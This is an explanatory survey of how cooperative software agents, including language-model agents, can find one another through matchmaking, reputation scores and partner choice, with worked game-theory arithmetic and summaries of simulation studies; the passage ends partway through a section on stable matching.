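# How cooperative AI agents find one another: partner choice, signals and reputation in multi-agent systems

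## Why cooperation fails when agents meet at random

In a multi-agent system, several software agents act on one another while each pursues its own goal. The agents may belong to different owners, and an agent often has to deal with others it has never met. Some are language-model agents, programs that make decisions by prompting a large language model, and they may buy, negotiate or share out work with strangers' agents. In many such encounters, both sides gain if both help, but each gains more by taking help and giving none. A helpful agent's results therefore depend heavily on whom it meets. Researchers have proposed ways of steering helpful agents towards each other, including central matchmakers, reputations and signals. All of them depart from the same baseline, random matching, in which an agent's behaviour doesn't affect whom it meets.

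### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects without knowing the other's move. A player who defects on a cooperator gets T, and the exploited cooperator gets S. Two cooperators get R each, and two defectors get P each. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, the ranking that Taylor and Nowak give. Since T beats R and P beats S, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, meaning the only pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

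The simplest prisoner's dilemma is the donation game, in which cooperating costs the giver c and gives the partner a larger benefit b. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates it with two people who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks: giving blood is a small cost to the donor and a large benefit to the recipient. With b = 3 and c = 1 the payoffs to an agent are these:

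| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | R = 3 − 1 = 2 | S = −1 |
| Agent defects | T = 3 | P = 0 |

Adding 1 to every entry gives the game (4, 3, 1, 0), on which Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained learning agents in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*. Adding a constant to all payoffs doesn't change which move is better or by how much, so conclusions about one version also apply to the other.

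Cooperation in this sense is different from teamwork. Two warehouse robots that share one reward for every parcel delivered have no reason to exploit each other, but they can still fail if there are several equally good plans and each robot picks a different one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) separates such common-payoff games from games with arbitrary payoffs, and attributes the difficulty of common-payoff games to uncertainty about which of several optimal joint actions each agent will select. The stag hunt lies between common-payoff games and the prisoner's dilemma, because hunting the stag together is best for both hunters, but only if the other turns up. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, included the stag hunt as a baseline and found that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly missed the better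 outcome. An agent that fails there has misjudged its own interest, whereas one that defects in a prisoner's dilemma has judged it correctly, so better reasoning will not lead it to cooperate.

### The random-matching calculation

Suppose a share x of a large population always cooperates, the rest always defect, and pairs form at random. Every agent then meets a cooperator with probability x, so a defector earns 3x on average. A cooperator receives the same 3x but loses 1 by helping, so it earns 3x − 1.

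The cooperator is 1 behind at every value of x. Making help more valuable does not close the gap, because b raises both payoffs equally: with b = 300 a cooperator would still trail by exactly c. (In a small population the gap is slightly wider, since a cooperator cannot meet itself. With 20 agents it is 1 + 3/19, or about 1.16.)

What this does to the population over time follows from the replicator dynamics, an equation under which strategies with above-average payoff grow:

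dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(3x − 1) − 3x] = −x(1 − x)

The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present, so cooperators decline until none are left. A population that starts with 90% cooperators falls to 50% after about 2.2 units of time and to 10% after about 4.4. Both types earn less as cooperators decline. Over this period the average payoff, 2x, falls from 1.8 to 0.2. By the end, defectors make up 90% of the population and earn 0.3 each, compared with the 1.7 that each cooperator earned at the start.

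The equation comes from biology, but it also applies when the owners of agents copy whatever earns more. Tewolde and colleagues used a step-by-step version to simulate users switching between six language models. In one-shot dilemmas, where recent models already defect almost always, the switching drove out the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o.

### Agents that learn

Selection removes cooperators. Learning could in principle lead to a different outcome, because a learning agent can change its own behaviour and might discover that cooperation benefits it in the long run.

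Q-learning is the standard simple case. For each situation s and each action a, the agent keeps a number Q(s, a), its running estimate of the long-run reward of taking that action there. After every round it nudges the number for the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is the value of the best action a′ available in it. The learning rate α sets the size of each update, and the discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The agent usually takes the action with the higher value, but occasionally tries one at random.

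Under random matching, an agent's choice doesn't affect whom it meets next. As long as nobody acts on the agent's past, its expected future reward is the same whether it cooperates or defects, which leaves only the immediate payoffs of 3x − 1 for cooperating and 3x for defecting. Making agents more patient therefore doesn't help. Anastassacos and colleagues tested patient agents (γ = 0.99) that tried a random move in 5% of rounds. Across 14 runs with random pairing, the agents quickly learned to defect and never learned a cooperative strategy.

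A standard worry about this kind of experiment is that independent learners treat each other as part of the surroundings, even though all of them are changing. Garrido-Merchán stresses that the single-agent theory behind Q-learning holds only if the others' behaviour stays fixed. This matters less than usual here because defection's payoff is higher by 1 at any x, so it stays ahead even as the others' learning changes x. The agreement with the replicator dynamics is also expected, since Garrido-Merchán treats evolutionary dynamics as the limit of learning rules as their steps shrink towards zero.

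Real learners take finite steps based on finite samples, though, which can allow some cooperation to survive. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2020) studies agents that test each action k times, each time against a new opponent, and then adopt the action with the higher average payoff. Defection prevails when k = 1, but when k is larger and the gains from defection are not too large, the population settles at a cooperation rate between 28% and 50%.

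The donation game above shows why. With one test of each strategy, cooperation looks better only if the cooperative test met a cooperator and the defecting test met a defector, which has probability x(1 − x). That is less than x, the current share of cooperators, so cooperation shrinks. With two tests of each, cooperation looks better whenever its tests met more cooperators than the defecting tests did. When cooperators are rare, the probability of this is roughly 2x, so cooperation grows, and the share of cooperators settles near 28%. The agents are making a sampling error that happens to benefit the group, and with four tests of each strategy the error is rare enough that cooperators die out again.

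Simulated Q-learners do not always learn to defect every time. In *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020), populations of 1,000 Q-learners played a public goods game, a social dilemma with many players, and their probability of defecting settled around 0.7. Continued random exploration may explain part of the remaining cooperation. A designer could not rely on this cooperation, because better information about payoffs would remove it.

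### When the same agents meet again

When two learners stay paired for many rounds instead of meeting at random, what one does now can affect what the other does next. Results for these fixed pairs conflict. In experiments by Anastassacos and colleagues, two Q-learners with no choice of partner ended up defecting every time. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) found pairs that moved in and out of cooperation in irregular cycles, provided the gains from cooperating were large. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners can reach a cooperative policy called Pavlov, which repeats a move that went well and switches after one that went badly. In its simulations, however, the result disappears if any one of three assumptions fails. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning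 paradigm* (2026) maps the outcome against learning rate and discount factor and finds regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection, with short-sighted learners defecting.

Two agents that instead learn by following the gradient of their own payoffs also usually end up in mutual defection. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) confirms this for isolated pairs but reports that a population of such learners can get out of mutual defection if their learning rates differ. So agents that play repeatedly can cooperate, but they don't do so reliably.

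Repetition makes direct reciprocity possible, in which agents help those who have helped them. One such strategy, Tit-for-Tat, cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's last observed action. If another round follows each round with probability w, two Tit-for-Tat players each earn 2 per round for an average of 1/(1 − w) rounds. A constant defector facing Tit-for-Tat gets 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperating with Tit-for-Tat is therefore better than always defecting when 2/(1 − w) > 3, that is, when w exceeds 1/3. For strangers in a large population, w is close to zero, so defecting is better.

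Indirect reciprocity, helping those who are known to have helped others, does not require the same two agents to meet twice. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* sets out the usual model, in which bystanders watch a donor's choice and update the donor's reputation using an assessment rule, which determines whether an observed action makes a reputation good or bad. Later partners help or refuse the donor based on that reputation. This can work even when agents are paired at random, because reputation changes how partners treat an agent without changing whom it meets. The calculation above therefore depends on both behaviour having no effect on meetings and partners being unable to tell a cooperator from a defector. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* describes the general requirement as a correlation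 between giving and receiving.

### Sorting and incentives

A change in matching can create that correlation through two effects. The sorting effect is what cooperators gain when who meets whom changes but everyone's behaviour stays the same. The incentive effect is how agents change their behaviour because they want to be chosen or kept as partners.

In a population with x = 0.5, cooperators earn 0.5 and defectors 1.5 under random matching. If cooperators meet only cooperators, they earn 2 and defectors earn 0. The average is 1 in both cases, since each act of help takes 1 from the helper and gives 3 to the recipient, whoever that is. In the donation game, sorting by itself therefore only moves benefits from defectors to cooperators. It is useful because it can make cooperation spread instead of defection, even when the sorting is imperfect. Cooperators earn more than defectors once their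 chance of meeting a cooperator exceeds a defector's chance by more than c/b, here one third. By contrast, an incentive effect raises the average at once, because some agents that would have defected now help.

Sorting and the incentive to keep partners are hard to tell apart in data. In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* (Wang, Suri and Watts, 2012), groups of 24 people played a 12-round prisoner's dilemma in which they could propose and cut links to partners. When they could do so every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game, while it declined in fixed networks. To measure sorting, the experimenters compared the share of links between two cooperators with the share that shuffling the players' identities would produce. They needed this comparison because with 90% cooperators, chance alone makes 81% of pairs cooperative.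 Cooperators were still linked to each other more often than chance would produce, which showed sorting. But cooperation collapsed near the end to the level of the groups with no choice of partner, which suggests that much of it had been aimed at securing future partnerships. *Play it Again* (Kamei and Putterman, 2013) describes the same mixture in earlier experiments, with selfish players signalling cooperativeness while it benefited them and defecting late. Bernard, Fanning and Yuksel (2017) designed an experiment to separate the effects, varying independently whether people could punish an uncooperative partner and whether they could replace one.

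A single cooperative act is limited evidence that an agent has a standing tendency to cooperate. The act may come from an agent that always helps, a Tit-for-Tat player, a defector improving its record or random exploration. When Anastassacos and colleagues let agents see only the last action of others, an unconditional cooperator and a Tit-for-Tat player that had just cooperated looked identical. A Tit-for-Tat player that had just punished a defector looked like a defector, so other agents became less likely to choose it as a partner.

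Incentives can even make an agent's acts diverge from its dispositions. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025) models an agent whose reciprocating partner may drop out. The agent can help the partner, at a one-time cost, to make that less likely. If the partner does drop out, the agent finds a replacement with probability f. Suppose b = 3, c = 1, helping costs 1, and the partner stays with probability 0.3, or 0.8 if helped. Unobserved help then benefits the agent only if f is below 0.3. If others are watching and treat a refusal as defection, helping benefits the agent at every f, and the benefit grows as f rises. Easy replacement thus strengthens the motive to help in public and weakens the motive to help in private. The model was not tested on artificial agents, but it is a reason to be wary of judging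 a matching design by the behaviour it makes visible.

### What a matching design has to supply

To improve on random matching, a system needs information that predicts how agents will behave. It also needs a rule for using that information to decide which agents meet. A matchmaker can apply the rule, or the agents can apply it themselves by choosing, refusing and leaving partners. Finally, agents need lasting identities so that the information stays linked to the agent it describes.

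The experiment by Wang and colleagues had all of this. Players saw everyone's choices for up to the previous five rounds. Both players had to agree to form a link, but either could cut it alone. Each player also kept one anonymous ID for the whole game, so nobody could escape a bad record by returning under a new ID. Laboratory staff can guarantee this for 24 people, but on an open network someone has to build a way to guarantee it, because an owner may be able to register the same software again under a new name.

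## Matching agents by ranking their past behaviour

The most direct way to use information about agents' behaviour is to give it to a central matchmaker. The matchmaker scores every agent on its past encounters, sorts the agents by score and groups those next to each other on the list. In a two-player game, the top two agents form a pair, the next two form another, and so on. The agents do not choose whom they meet. An operator that runs every encounter on its own platform could match agents this way and ensure that each score stays with the right agent.

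### How much sorting cooperation needs

Let p be the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator, and q the probability that a defector does. The threshold of c/b for the gap between them, mentioned earlier, comes from comparing average payoffs: a cooperator earns pb − c and a defector qb, so cooperators are ahead when

(p − q)b > c

Bergstrom (2003), in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, called the difference p − q the index of assortativity. It is 0 under random matching and 1 when each type meets only its own type. Cooperation requires a lower index when the benefit is larger. Biologists know the same inequality as Hamilton's rule, with the relatedness of two animals in place of the index, and Bergstrom works out the connection.

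The two probabilities are linked, because every mixed pair contains one cooperator and one defector. If a share x of the population cooperates, then x(1 − p) = (1 − x)q, as Sobkowicz (2003) writes in *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation*, a short paper that restates and extends Bergstrom's model. Writing a for the index and solving gives

p = a + (1 − a)x and q = (1 − a)x

With b = 3 and c = 1, as before, and half the population cooperating, an index above 1/3 means p is above 2/3 and q is below 1/3. Random matching among 300 agents would produce about 75 mixed pairs, and the matchmaker has to get that number below 50. The index is the fraction of the mixed pairs expected by chance that the matchmaker avoids, so the matchmaker has to avoid more than a third of them at every x.

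Avoiding a third of the mixed pairs gets harder as cooperators become rarer. When 10% of agents cooperate, p has to exceed 0.4, so a cooperator must meet other cooperators more than four times as often as it would by chance.

### Errors in the scores

Bergstrom's model also covers matching on imperfect information. Suppose each agent is rated good or bad, each rating is correct with probability 0.8, and the matchmaker pairs agents with the same rating. If half the agents cooperate, cooperators make up 80% of those rated good and 20% of those rated bad. A cooperator therefore meets a cooperator with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and a defector meets one with probability 0.32. The index is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, just above the required 1/3.

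If only 10% of agents cooperate, 26 of every 100 have a good rating, but 18 of those 26 are defectors who were rated wrongly. The index drops to 0.17 and cooperators become less common. The index is also 0.17 when 90% cooperate, because most agents with a bad rating are then cooperators, so a defector that the matchmaker has correctly identified is still paired with a cooperator more often than not.

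Sobkowicz shows that this pattern is general. With imperfect ratings the index falls to zero at both ends, so a population of defectors is always stable and a population of cooperators never is. Solving the model for b = 3 and c = 1 gives these values:

| Accuracy of the ratings | Cooperation grows only from a starting share above | It then settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | never grows | 0% |
| 80% | 33% | 67% |
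| 90% | 8% | 92% |
| 95% | 3% | 97% |

If the ratings are less than about 79% accurate, no starting point is high enough. The minimum accuracy is lower when helping is worth more, at about 66% for b = 10.

Perfect ratings are not enough either if the matchmaker has few agents to choose from. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert (2025), in *Positive and negative selective assortment*, study agents that look at k random candidates and pick one of their own type if there is one. In a prisoner's dilemma, this rule suits a matchmaker better than agents choosing for themselves, because a defector would rather have a cooperator as a partner. If x is the share of cooperators in the population, a cooperator finds another with probability 1 − (1 − x)^k, while a defector meets a cooperator only if all k candidates cooperate, which has probability x^k. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, two candidates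 are enough for cooperation to grow if it starts above 21%, and it settles at 79%. With ten candidates, the threshold falls to 4% and cooperation settles at 96%. It never reaches 100%, because a lone defector among cooperators is always matched with a cooperator and earns more than they do.

### Starting cooperation or preserving it

Biologists first turned to non-random meeting to explain how cooperation begins. Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza (1982), in *Assortment of encounters and evolution of cooperativeness*, argued that game theory had trouble explaining the first steps of some social behaviours because it assumed random encounters. In the model of non-random meeting most used in later work, an agent meets its own type with a fixed probability and otherwise meets someone at random. Even a very rare cooperator then meets another with at least that probability, so cooperation in the donation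 game can spread from a tiny share of the population if the fixed probability exceeds c/b.

Where relatives live close together, it is reasonable to assume that cooperators will meet each other even when they are rare. A matchmaker that uses records of past behaviour can achieve this only if its scores are nearly perfect and it ranks the whole population at once. Two cooperators among a thousand agents would then end up at the top of the list and meet. If the scores contain ordinary errors, or the matchmaker ranks only a few agents at a time, cooperators must reach some minimum share of the population by other means before ranking can help them.

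The payoffs can also create such a minimum, even if the index is the same at every x. *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas* (Nax and Rigos, 2015) finds that some prisoner's dilemmas have a range of index values at which universal cooperation and universal defection are both stable. If S in the donation game above is lowered from −1 to −2, so that exploited cooperators lose more, universal cooperation is stable when the index is above 1/3 and universal defection is stable when it is below 1/2. At an index of 0.4, cooperation spreads if more than two thirds of the agents already cooperate and dies out otherwise. In the unmodified donation game the range is a single point, c/b, so calculations based on that game may understate how hard it is to start cooperation.

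In a second model, Nax and Rigos let the agents vote on how strictly to sort, guided by their latest payoff. Cooperators who have done well with each other tend to vote for more sorting, and defectors who have just exploited a cooperator tend to vote for less. Only full sorting or none lasts in the long run, and in the prisoner's dilemma the outcome depends on the exact payoffs and the starting point. Nax and Rigos assume that sorting costs nothing, and they expect that costs could explain the intermediate levels of sorting found in real systems.

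### A matchmaker for learning agents

The DeepMind paper *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of ranking in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn from reward. A population of 50 agents trained in two five-player social dilemma games, each lasting 1,000 steps.

In Cleanup, players earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted aquifer, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. A player who holds back therefore gets fewer apples now but leaves the group with more in the long run. In both games, a player can also give up one point to fine another player 50 points.

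The matchmaker ranked agents by a cooperativeness score and put those of similar rank in the same game. For Cleanup, the score was the number of steps an agent spent cleaning in its last game. For Harvest, it was based on the difference between an agent's return and the average return of all players, and a lower return counted as more cooperative.

The experimenters combined random or ranked grouping with an evolved inner reward. This was a tiny neural network that added to an agent's reward an amount depending on how well it and the other players were doing. Selection acted on these networks over many games, while the agents' behaviour changed by ordinary learning within games. Each agent either had an inner reward of its own, which spread if that agent did well, or shared one with all the players in its game, which spread if the group did well. These are the results for inner rewards based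 on what players had recently earned:

| Grouping | Inner reward | Total reward in Cleanup | Total reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | Individual | No better | Moderately better |
| Ranked | None | No better | No better |
| Ranked | Individual | Very high | Very high |
| Random | Shared | Very high | Very high |

Ranking alone achieved nothing. One likely reason is that the agents could not detect the incentive it created. An agent that cleaned in one game got better partners in the next, but it learned only from rewards within the current game, where cleaning only meant fewer apples. Selection could copy the networks of successful agents, but further learning would have pushed the copies back towards picking apples. When agents also had an inner reward, selection could act on that, and learning did not undo it. Ranking may also have failed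 because the agents hardly ever cleaned, so grouping the best of them together still left the aquifer dirty. Wang, Hughes and colleagues did not distinguish between these explanations, but both fit the conclusion that ranking needs some existing cooperation to work.

The shared inner reward did as well as ranking and needed no matchmaker, so it is the better method for a developer who trains all the agents. It is of little use on a network where the agents were already trained by different owners, and a matchmaker may be the only one of the two methods available there.

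### What the scores measured

Wang, Hughes and colleagues say that their matchmaking relies on honest signals of cooperativeness and that such signals are normally unavailable in games of this type. Their two scores show that an honest signal is hard to construct even with full access to the game.

The Cleanup score measures effort, so an agent gets credit for choosing to clean even if the cleaning does little for the group. The score covers only one game, but it is a fairly direct measure of an agent's willingness to make sacrifices. An owner who knew the formula could train an agent to clean just to raise its score, but nobody in the experiment had a reason to.

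The Harvest score has deeper problems, because low earnings have many causes. Suppose five players finish with these returns:

| Player | Return |
|---|---|
| Picks greedily | 120 |
| Picks fairly greedily | 90 |
| Holds back to let apples regrow | 60 |
| Picks 120 apples, pays two fines | 20 |
| Gets stuck in a corner | 10 |

The average is 60. The stuck player ranks as the most cooperative and the punished one comes second, both ahead of the only player that showed restraint. Fines were not rare, and agents with individual inner rewards fined each other more in Harvest than agents with a shared inner reward based on recent earnings. A fine is supposed to punish greed, but here it improves the offender's score and therefore the group it joins next.

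Comparing returns with an average causes problems even when every player is competent and nobody is fined. If the average covers the five players in a game, five restrained players all score about zero, and so do five greedy ones. The scores therefore become less informative as the matchmaker gets better at grouping similar players together. If the average covers the whole population, a group of restrained players that has kept its orchard alive earns more than average, so it ranks as uncooperative.

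Ranked grouping nevertheless did very well in Harvest once agents had individual inner rewards, so the score must have been informative enough in that population. The agents had similar abilities and none were trying to exploit the formula. Neither condition is safe to assume among agents from many developers. A better score for Harvest would measure agents' choices directly, such as how often an agent leaves the last apples of a patch when it could have taken them.

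### Scores that reflect an agent's company

Social scientists call this kind of ranking meritocratic matching. Agents are grouped by merit, so high contributors end up with other high contributors. In theory this protects cooperators from exploitation and gives selfish agents a reason to contribute, since contributing gets them into better groups. A simulation study, *A Bad Barrel Spoils a Good Apple* (2022), tested what happens when the matchmaker cannot see individual merit clearly.

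The simulation had 160 agents in 20 groups of eight. Of these agents, 40% were cooperative by disposition and the rest were selfish. An agent that contributed gave up 3 units to produce 4.5, which its group shared equally, so it got back about 0.56 units from its own contribution. Agents of both types were more likely to contribute if many others in their group had done so, and they repeated behaviour that had benefited them, but cooperative agents started with a lower threshold for contributing. Every 100 rounds, agents dissatisfied with their group could leave, and the matchmaker assigned those with the highest merit to the most cooperative groups that had room.

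When merit meant an agent's own full record, agents were about three times as likely to share a group with their own type as with the other type, and cooperative agents contributed the most. When merit meant the recent cooperation rate of the agent's previous group, cooperative agents contributed much less. Those that had started in a selfish group stopped contributing so that they would not be exploited, and their group's poor record then kept them out of better groups.

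The comparison changed two things, so it can't show that the group averages alone caused the lower cooperation. Agents with full individual records also began in groups sorted by their first move, whereas the others began in random groups. In an additional test, the matchmaker kept the random start but ranked agents by their own last ten decisions, and cooperation did not improve. By then a cooperative agent in a selfish group was behaving selfishly, so an accurate record of its recent behaviour was as misleading as the group average. The full record did better at least partly because it included early contributions, made before the group had changed the agent's behaviour.

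*A Bad Barrel Spoils a Good Apple* recounts an earlier simulation by Nax and colleagues that had a more hopeful result. Cooperation arose even when the matchmaker used individual merit only 1% of the time and group merit otherwise. The agents in that simulation all had the same disposition and imitated whatever succeeded, so it had no well-meaning agents that a bad start could trap. Neither simulation used language-model agents, but the later one is the closer comparison because language-model agents adjust to how others treat them and differ from one model to another.

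The study also tested a remedy in which agents played occasional two-player games with contacts outside their group. The matchmaker averaged the record from these games with the group's record wherever members of the receiving group were close enough to know it. This hardly helped when contacts were chosen at random, because selfish agents that kept meeting cooperative ones learned to cooperate in pairs, and the pair records of the two types then looked much the same. Cooperation among cooperative agents rose clearly only when the network was already partly sorted, with most contacts between agents of the same type, and agents played only with contacts who had behaved as they had. Without the second condition, the effect was weaker but still present. Even with both conditions, cooperation stayed well below the level reached with full records, and agents were about 1.5 times as likely to share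 a group with their own type.

Cooperation hovered around 34% when the agents' decisions were more random, while cooperative agents quickly settled into stable cooperation when decisions were less random. The trap for cooperative agents and the benefit of the network were both strongest at the intermediate level of randomness used in the main experiments, so their size depends on a setting that nobody has measured in real agents.

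Better information barely changed the behaviour of selfish agents in any of the main comparisons. Nearly all the gain came from sorting, as cooperative agents found each other. The incentive predicted by the theory did not appear within the simulation's 400 rounds. Sorting may even have slowed the selfish agents' learning, because they learned to cooperate mainly through contact with cooperative agents. In runs without matching, the population as a whole did best when groups stayed together for more than 10,000 rounds, whatever their composition.

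## Letting agents choose partners from a visible record

A matchmaker needs an operator that sees every encounter and decides who meets. Without one, agents can look at each other's past behaviour and pick partners themselves. A cooperative agent may then get to play more games, which gives even a selfish agent a reason to cooperate. But defectors can look for cooperators too, and they gain the most from finding one.

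### Choice and refusal based on private experience

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Choice and Refusal of Partners* (Stanley, Ashlock and Tesfatsion, 1994) presents an early computer model in which players choose some partners and refuse others. Mutual cooperation emerged faster than when every player had to play all the others. *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues) tests a slightly simpler version with 30 players and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

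Each player keeps an estimate of the payoff from a game with each other player. All estimates start at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. After a game, the new estimate is 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times the payoff just received. In every round, a player makes an offer to the player it rates highest and refuses offers from anyone it rates below 1.6. The record is private, since players learn only from their own games.

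The numbers determine how much bad behaviour a cooperator tolerates. One defection by a partner lowers the cooperator's estimate from 3 to 2.1, which is still acceptable, but a second in a row lowers it to 1.47 and ends the relationship. If a partner defects in every third game, the estimate always stays above 1.6. That partner earns about 3.7 per game, while a player that always cooperates with it earns 2. Ashlock and colleagues report that predatory players in the earlier simulations formed lasting relationships with victims, within what the victims tolerated.

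Strategies evolved over many tournaments, with the 20 best surviving each time and their offspring replacing the other ten. When players met at random and could not refuse, many of the 40 populations got stuck at various levels of partial cooperation. With choice and refusal, nearly all either cooperated fully or settled into a pattern where each player defected once against every other player and then cooperated. The tolerance level let a player defect once without being refused.

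Stricter players did not reliably do better. When the experimenters reduced the weight on past experience from 0.7 to 0.4, players refused a partner after one defection, and some populations ended up with everyone refusing everyone else. In other runs, the tolerance level and the weight evolved along with the strategies. Players typically came to reject anyone who had defected once against a cooperator, and average payoffs were lower than with the fixed settings but higher than with random partners.

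### From defection to Tit-for-Tat

An agent's private experience doesn't help it judge a stranger, so Anastassacos and colleagues made the record public. Each of their Q-learning agents could see every other agent's last action and nothing else about it.

Each round begins with a selection phase, in which each agent picks one of the others. The chosen agent must play, so a popular agent may play several games in a round. In the play phase, each pair plays one prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent has one neural network for picking partners and another for playing. Both learn only from the agent's own payoffs, which come only from the games. An agent's move can depend only on its partner's last action, so it has four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, Tit-for-Tat, or the reverse of Tit-for-Tat.

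Averaged over 14 runs, the population went through these stages:

| Approximate episode | Partner choice | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nearly uninformed | Almost all agents learn to defect |
| 2,500 | Agents increasingly pick partners that have just cooperated | Most agents defect against them |
| 5,000 | Cooperators are easy to find | More agents retaliate, and exploitation falls steeply |
| 10,000 | 90% of chosen partners cooperated in their last game | Mutual cooperation overtakes exploitation |
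| 15,000 | Stable | Most games are mutual cooperation, and most agents play Tit-for-Tat |

When paired at random, the same learners kept defecting throughout. They were far simpler than today's language-model agents, so the order of the stages is more informative than the episode numbers.

### Why exploitation comes first

Learning to pick a cooperator has an immediate benefit, because a defector gets 4 by picking a cooperator but only 1 by picking another defector. The benefit of learning to cooperate comes later and depends on what others have already learned. Cooperating attracts extra games only once agents pick partners by their records, and at first most of those games are with defectors and earn the cooperator nothing. Around episode 2,500, agents with cooperative records received most of the invitations but earned about as much as everyone else.

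Exploitation can also cause its own decline by favouring agents that retaliate. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 from a visiting defector, whereas one that retaliates gets 1. The visitor's last action is public, so a Tit-for-Tat player recognises a habitual defector before the game starts. As retaliation spreads, a defector that picks a partner with a cooperative record more often gets 1 instead of 4.

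None of this can start unless some agent cooperates, and early on much of the cooperation is accidental. Agents made a random move in 5% of games, so an agent that had learned to defect still cooperated in about 2.5% of them. If all 20 agents have learned to defect, an agent looking for a partner has about a 38% chance of finding at least one cooperative record among the other 19. With a tenth as many random moves, that chance would be below 5%.

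This helps explain why the exploration rate mattered so much. With less exploration, the population didn't reach cooperation even after twice as many episodes, while more exploration moved it through the stages faster but left it less cooperative. Random actions help to start cooperation, but once the population is cooperating, a random defection damages the agent's record and can provoke retaliation. Lowering the exploration rate over time might avoid this problem, but the experimenters kept it fixed within each run.

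In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) analyse learners that keep or replace a partner according to a fixed rule. They prove that cooperation cannot emerge from a non-cooperative start unless agents differ enough in how often they cooperate. If all agents cooperate equally often, they gain nothing by switching partners.

### How many invitations make cooperation pay

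The following arithmetic is illustrative and uses the same payoffs. Suppose that an exploiter finds one unconditional cooperator per round and earns 4, but nobody invites it because its last action was a defection. A cooperative agent also finds one cooperator per round, earns 3, and receives k extra invitations from agents that cooperate with it. It does better than the exploiter when

3 + 3k > 4

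or when k is above 1/3. One extra invitation every three rounds is enough to break even.

If only a share g of the inviting agents cooperate, the required number rises to 1/(3g). At g = 0.5, the agent needs two invitations every three rounds. If none of the inviters cooperate, as is nearly the case in the exploitation stage, no number of invitations is enough.

Each cooperator receives more invitations when cooperators are scarce. Suppose 6 of 20 agents have a cooperative record and everyone invites one of those 6. Each of the 6 gets about 3.3 invitations per round on average, so cooperating beats exploiting as soon as a tenth of the inviters cooperate. This low threshold suggests that the exploitation stage lasts partly because agents are slow to discover the value of a good record.

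Retaliation further reduces the number of extra invitations the cooperative agent needs. If a share t of the partners an exploiter picks play Tit-for-Tat, the exploiter's average payoff from these games is 4 − 3t. At t = 1/3 this equals 3, and the cooperative agent needs no extra invitations.

Agents here can influence how many games they play, so the result depends on the payoff for a game relative to the payoff for not playing. Under random matching they had no such influence, and adding a constant to every payoff changed nothing that mattered. Subtracting 1 from every payoff gives the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, in which a cooperative agent needs more than one extra invitation every two rounds. It also loses 1 when a defector invites it, so attracting more games hurts it if fewer than a third of the inviters cooperate. In the experiment, extra games could never reduce an agent's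 total. Partner choice will probably be harder to establish when agents can lose money in a bad encounter.

### What one remembered action leaves out

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, point out that an agent could abuse such a short record by cooperating occasionally to attract a partner and then exploiting that partner. Whether this earns more than steady cooperation depends on how many invitations a good record brings. Suppose all other agents always cooperate and invite only agents whose last action was cooperative. If a good record brings one invitation per round, steady cooperation earns 12 over two rounds, defecting in one round and cooperating in the next to repair the record earns 11, and constant defection earns 8. If it brings 0.4 invitations per round, alternating is best, earning 8.6 compared with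 8.4 for steady cooperation and 8 for constant defection.

The agents that Anastassacos and colleagues trained could not have learned to defect only when their own record was good, because when they played they saw their partner's last action but not their own. The cooperation at the end of the experiment is therefore no evidence that a one-action record would sustain cooperation among agents that track their own reputation, which a language-model agent can easily do.

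Dasgupta and Musolesi instead used a lifetime score that rises by 1 when an agent cooperates and falls by 1 when it defects. Under this rule, one good deed can't repair a bad history, but an agent with a long good history can defect many times and keep a high score. An agent with a score of 1,000 could defect 50 times and still rank above one with a score of 900. Recent actions need enough weight for a change in behaviour to show up quickly, but too much weight would again let one good deed make up for a bad history.

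Both experiments also give everyone free access to the same accurate record. Agents on an open network would have to get the record from someone who could make mistakes or lie.

### Giving the chosen agent a say

In the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, a defector could always play with a cooperator by picking one. Most real arrangements between strangers need both sides to agree. Wang and Wu (2025), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, study this case using stable matching, an idea from economics. A matching is stable if no two agents would both rather have each other than their current partners. Wang and Wu also require that neither agent in a pair would prefer the result of changing its own move.

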